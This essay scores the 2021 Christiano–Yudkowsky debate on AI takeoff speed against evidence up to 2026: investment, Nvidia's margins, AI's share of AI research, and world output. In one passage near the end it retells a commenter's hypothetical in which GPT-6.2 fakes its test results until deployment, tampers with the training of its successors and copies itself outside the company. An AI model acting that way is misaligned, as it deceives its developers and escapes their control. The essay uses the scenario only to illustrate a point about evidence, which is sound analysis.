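The Olympiad medal is the only outcome on which both men had agreed numbers, but other statements in the logs can now be checked. On investment and on the use of AI in AI research, events have followed Christiano's description fairly closely. World output has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano also expected that this early. Christiano was wrong about Nvidia. Yudkowsky's central claim concerns a threshold that AI has not reached, so five years of fairly smooth progress are weak evidence about that claim.

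### Investment

On the evening of 14 September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected chipmakers to expand so fast that the prices of their inputs soared. He also expected investors to bid up AI companies until a significant fraction of world output went into AI research, hardware and new computing clusters. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, which had shot up without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano said he was betting on something like trillions of dollars. He thought investors would pay largely in the hope of future profit, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that "this all sure does sound 'pretty darn prohibited' on my model", and asked what Christiano's view ruled out at some earlier date, so that they could bet on that.

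The phrase sounds stronger out of context. Yudkowsky was objecting to the whole picture of both spending and revenue in the trillions. He said AI investment would grow fast mainly if AI could earn huge profits that regulators couldn't block, as Bitcoin mining had. He could imagine a copy of GPT-5 talking hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income, though he didn't expect it. Seventy-two minutes later, he allowed that Christiano's preliminaries might come true, with "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D", but said the decisive AI could still be an odd prototype off to one side.

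Spending has risen most of the way to the level Christiano described. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, then raised their plans in July. Some of this money isn't for AI, and a data centre isn't research, but Christiano had included new clusters in his list. The $725 billion is about 0.6 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion.

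Revenue is much further behind. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion in August 2026. If both reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of the four big spenders' outlay. So investors are paying in the hope of future profit, as Christiano said they would. The world hasn't reached the state Yudkowsky called prohibited, but it is much closer to it than someone who took that word literally should have expected.

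Christiano also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A rise of 77 percent is far smaller than that tenfold jump.

Later, bolder forecasts of the investment boom were also too low. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected spending on a trillion-dollar scale. Investment has exceeded his projections, and a 2026 scorecard of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the investment forecast as his most clearly vindicated claim.

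Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that the models built by Cotra and Davidson were close on how much developers would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But he said they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200 percent a year, a tripling. Christiano had guessed in 2021 that efficiency would double about once a year while people did the research. Over five years, tripling annually gives a 243-fold gain, while doubling gives 32-fold. Progress that fast can still be smooth, but it shortens timelines, which makes Christiano's doubling test harder to pass.

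Christiano had described this possibility too. In the LessWrong comments, he wrote that if takeoff was fast, the most likely reason was that investment in AI research never rose above 1 percent of the economy. AI companies would then still be a tiny part of the economy when the explosion began. If AI took over its own development in the next year or two, the situation would look a lot like that.

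### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's clearest miss concerned Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He said in the same chat that Nvidia was selling them at a tenfold markup because of its lead over competitors, and that the lead wouldn't last. He thought rivals had had little to gain by catching up because Nvidia had historically sold few chips for anything but games, and he said Google had caught up very quickly with its own chips. He therefore expected the markup to shrink, computing to get cheaper, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted losing the same bet the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70 percent, but he liked it even more for the following year.

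The market has since become enormous, and Nvidia still dominates it. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, with $89 billion of it from data centres. Nvidia's gross margin, a rough guide to its markup, was about 65 percent in the year to January 2022 and about 75 percent in the year to January 2025, so its average prices rose from nearly three times the cost of production to about four times. These figures cover the whole company, so they can't be used to test the tenfold estimate for AI chips. But the markup rose when Christiano expected it to fall. He spoke of an "eventual" move away from Nvidia's chips and gave no date, so he could still be right.

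Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for this, since he said he had no counterprediction and Christiano warned him not to say in retrospect that he had been right. But his remark that a tenfold markup seemed "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs" has become more persuasive with time. Christiano generally argues that competitors close the gap when the prize is big enough, but the prize is now several hundred billion dollars a year and one company has kept its lead for five years.

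This is some evidence that leads can last in crowded fields. It would matter more if the leader were an AI model developer, because the takeoff argument is about how far one developer can get ahead of the others.

### AI in AI research

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad, improve gradually, and make coding much faster well before the end. Yudkowsky thought a powerful prototype might appear before anyone had automated much of AI research, perhaps because big companies hadn't adopted the earlier versions.

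AI laboratories have begun using AI systems in their own research and development. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

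These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. Independent estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, point the same way. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

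The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected some recent values downwards by as much as 20 percent, and other estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months. The acceleration fits Christiano's picture, in which doubling times shrink as AI takes on more of the work. However, he was talking about the speed of research, while METR measures the length of tasks.

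There is much less evidence that research as a whole has sped up. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. From September 2024 to September 2026 it rose by about 14 points a year, so the pace didn't visibly increase while Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. AI's help may be keeping the pace up as the remaining problems get harder, but the index can't separate that from the effect of more spending.

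Smaller studies also show a gap between doing tasks and producing results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. AI would have this effect if it made about 36 percent of release work 2.8 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Help Net Security noted that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

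Christiano had said he meant the output of the whole field, including its real bottlenecks, so he can't yet say that AI has doubled the speed of research. But the process he described is recognisably under way. Yudkowsky had allowed a month or less between mediocre self-improvers and great ones. If the coding assistants of 2025 count as mediocre self-improvers, the gap is already longer than a year. He could reply that they don't count, because an assistant that writes code for people isn't yet redesigning itself. Nobody agreed in 2021 on what would count as a mediocre self-improver, so it's hard to say clearly whose view this favours.

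### Output and regulation

Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly", and GDP has stayed on trend. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew between 3 and 4 percent in every year from 2022 to 2025, much as it did before the pandemic. Four years of growth at 3.5 percent increase output by about 15 percent, while Christiano's test requires an increase of 100 percent. Output jumped in 2021 as the world recovered from the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed in the chat that such a year shouldn't count.

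AI does contribute a little through the money spent on it. The four companies plan to raise their capital spending by about $315 billion from 2025 to 2026, or about a quarter of a percent of world output. Yudkowsky granted in the chat that spending on this scale could well raise output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he expected bureaucratic obstacles to prevent a much larger increase.

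Christiano never said that growth would take off by 2026, so the fact that it hasn't is little evidence against him by itself. A LessWrong commenter made a better argument against him in 2025. Most people in 2021 would have been surprised to hear that anyone could soon use a language model good enough for a Math Olympiad gold medal while the economy barely changed, and the commenter thought Christiano should be more surprised than Yudkowsky. I think this is right, although "should" needs a qualification.

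AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but from a tiny base. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earn $135 billion, about 0.1 percent of world output, and if their revenue tripled every year it would not reach 3 percent until 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Christiano can explain easily enough why economic growth has not sped up by 2026, but if these dates held, AI would be doing research alone before its ordinary economic effects became large, which is closer to the order of events Yudkowsky expected.

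Some people think the output test was a poor measure anyway. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes people in AI safety relied on less, because they are unclear and have several definitions, including Christiano's. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development.

Other people are still willing to bet on output. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made on X in August 2026 between the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on one side, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on the other. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, which rules out a rebound from a recession, the problem Yudkowsky raised about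 the pandemic. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even if the chance of explosive growth is 20 percent.

A win for MacAskill's side would favour Christiano over Yudkowsky, who doesn't expect such a quarter, but it wouldn't meet the doubling test. Growth of 15 percent a year doubles output in about five years, and the United States accounts for about 25 percent of the world economy. If the US economy grew 15 percent and the rest of the world 3 percent, world output would grow about 6 percent. A loss would be weak evidence in the debate, since both Yudkowsky and an economist who thinks AI is an ordinary technology would have predicted it.

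Regulation explains less of the flat line than Yudkowsky suggested. Governments place few restrictions on who may release software, yet Demirer and colleagues found that most of the extra coding did not lead to extra releases. McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. Yudkowsky also blamed slow adoption and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries", and the surveys fit that part of his account well.

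Yudkowsky was also right about where the money would appear, since coding assistants were one of his two choices for a jump in income. Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most $320 million a year after five years. That was far too low, as coding assistants have become one of the main things AI companies sell. But their income grew over several years and many releases, and Christiano's error was about how fast it would grow.

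### What people said in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter reread part of the first takeoff log and thought Christiano looked "mildly better", because Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. The commenter found it hard to be sure, since Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. The commenter also counted Nvidia against Christiano and the Olympiad in Yudkowsky's favour.

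Another participant in that discussion thought it was too soon to call the prediction of a fast takeoff a mistake. They argued that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, that two systems had won gold medals eight months later, and that if AI matched Einstein within a couple of years, that would still be very fast. Someone replied that Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, had defined "fast" as weeks or hours, not years. A commenter who had worked at MIRI also remembered the claim as a jump, within days, weeks or months, from AI that could do almost no intellectual work to AI that could overpower humanity.

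The reply is a good one, because someone who expected the whole process to take weeks has been wrong for several years and shouldn't redefine "fast" to include what happened. But it doesn't settle the 2021 dispute, because Yudkowsky already accepted then that GPT-3 and Codex were precursors and expected the sudden part to come later.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user lc, set off a longer argument. It reviews Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and originally said that he "is surrounded by other people who have predicted the rocket's trajectory pretty precisely", where the rocket's trajectory is the course of AI. A commenter called this misleading because, in their view, the description fit basically just Christiano, whose lead over Yudkowsky "isn't huge" and who had lost the Olympiad bet.

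The same commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a 40 percent chance of a slow takeoff by his own four-year definition, down from about two in three in 2022. If the report is accurate, his odds went from 2 to 1 in favour to 3 to 2 against. This change of about 1.6 bits is larger than the shift towards Yudkowsky from the Olympiad result, and it leaves Christiano less confident in his own prediction than Metaculus forecasters were in late 2025. The commenter gave no reasons for the change, but shorter timelines could explain it, as they could the fall in the Metaculus forecast.

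Someone else answered that it was obviously not just Christiano, since they and others had read his arguments at the time and agreed. Around 2018 they had found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anyone saw anything remotely comparable. People now say that this was never a prediction, only something MIRI's model didn't rule out. The commenter wasn't sure about that, but knew that deferring to MIRI's writing as they understood it would have led to bad predictions. A third person pointed to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky that explicitly leaves the speed open and argues for preparing for the fastest plausible case.

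The first commenter withdrew the claim that Christiano stood alone, but still held that nobody had predicted the course of AI precisely, though Christiano came closer than Yudkowsky. lc reworded the sentence. The commenter's revised view is probably the fairest short verdict on the years so far, and even Christiano's critics in the thread accepted it.

### Smooth progress before a threshold

lc also argued that the sharp gain in ability Yudkowsky warned of has not arrived, although AI companies already use their models heavily in research. People should therefore expect gradually stronger systems until those systems are running everything. One reply disputed the "heavily". AI research still waits for people, the commenter said, because models can't yet judge their own work over long periods, so nobody should have expected a sharp turn by now.

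Another reply separated ability from danger. Suppose the danger from AI is zero until its ability reaches some level and rises steadily after that. If AI is 50 units short of that level and gains one unit a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts rising, though the pace of progress hasn't changed. In the commenter's story, GPT-6 seems acceptable, but GPT-6.2, an ordinary step up, fakes its test results until the company deploys it, then tampers with the training of its successors and copies itself outside the company.

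The example shows why a smooth record can't rule out an abrupt change. But the record isn't evidence for one either, because the first 50 months would look the same if the level were 500 units away or didn't exist.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2021 someone who believed in the threshold thought AI was equally likely to cross it in any of the next 25 years. They would have given an 80 percent chance of no crossing in the first five years, while someone who believed there was no threshold would have given 100 percent. Five years without a crossing therefore favour the second person by 5 to 4, or about a third of a bit of evidence. If the believer had spread the probability evenly over ten years instead, the evidence would amount to one bit. Yudkowsky gave no such distribution, so it is impossible to calculate how much the quiet years count against him. They don't count in his favour,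 because his opponents expected them with at least as much confidence.

Smooth progress is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's broader view that technology often jumps. In 2021 he expected more sharp, jagged surprises before the end. One LessWrong commenter, who still expects Christiano's central predictions to fail and would bet on it at 2 to 1, admitted the smoothness so far had been mildly surprising. The commenter also said the old debate was mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research competently.

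Christiano warned Yudkowsky not to claim credit afterwards for a future that both their views allowed. By the same rule, Christiano can take credit for predicting the investment and the gradual spread of AI through research, because he described both beforehand and Yudkowsky doubted them. But he can't take much credit for the absence of an intelligence explosion so far, because Yudkowsky never said when one would happen.
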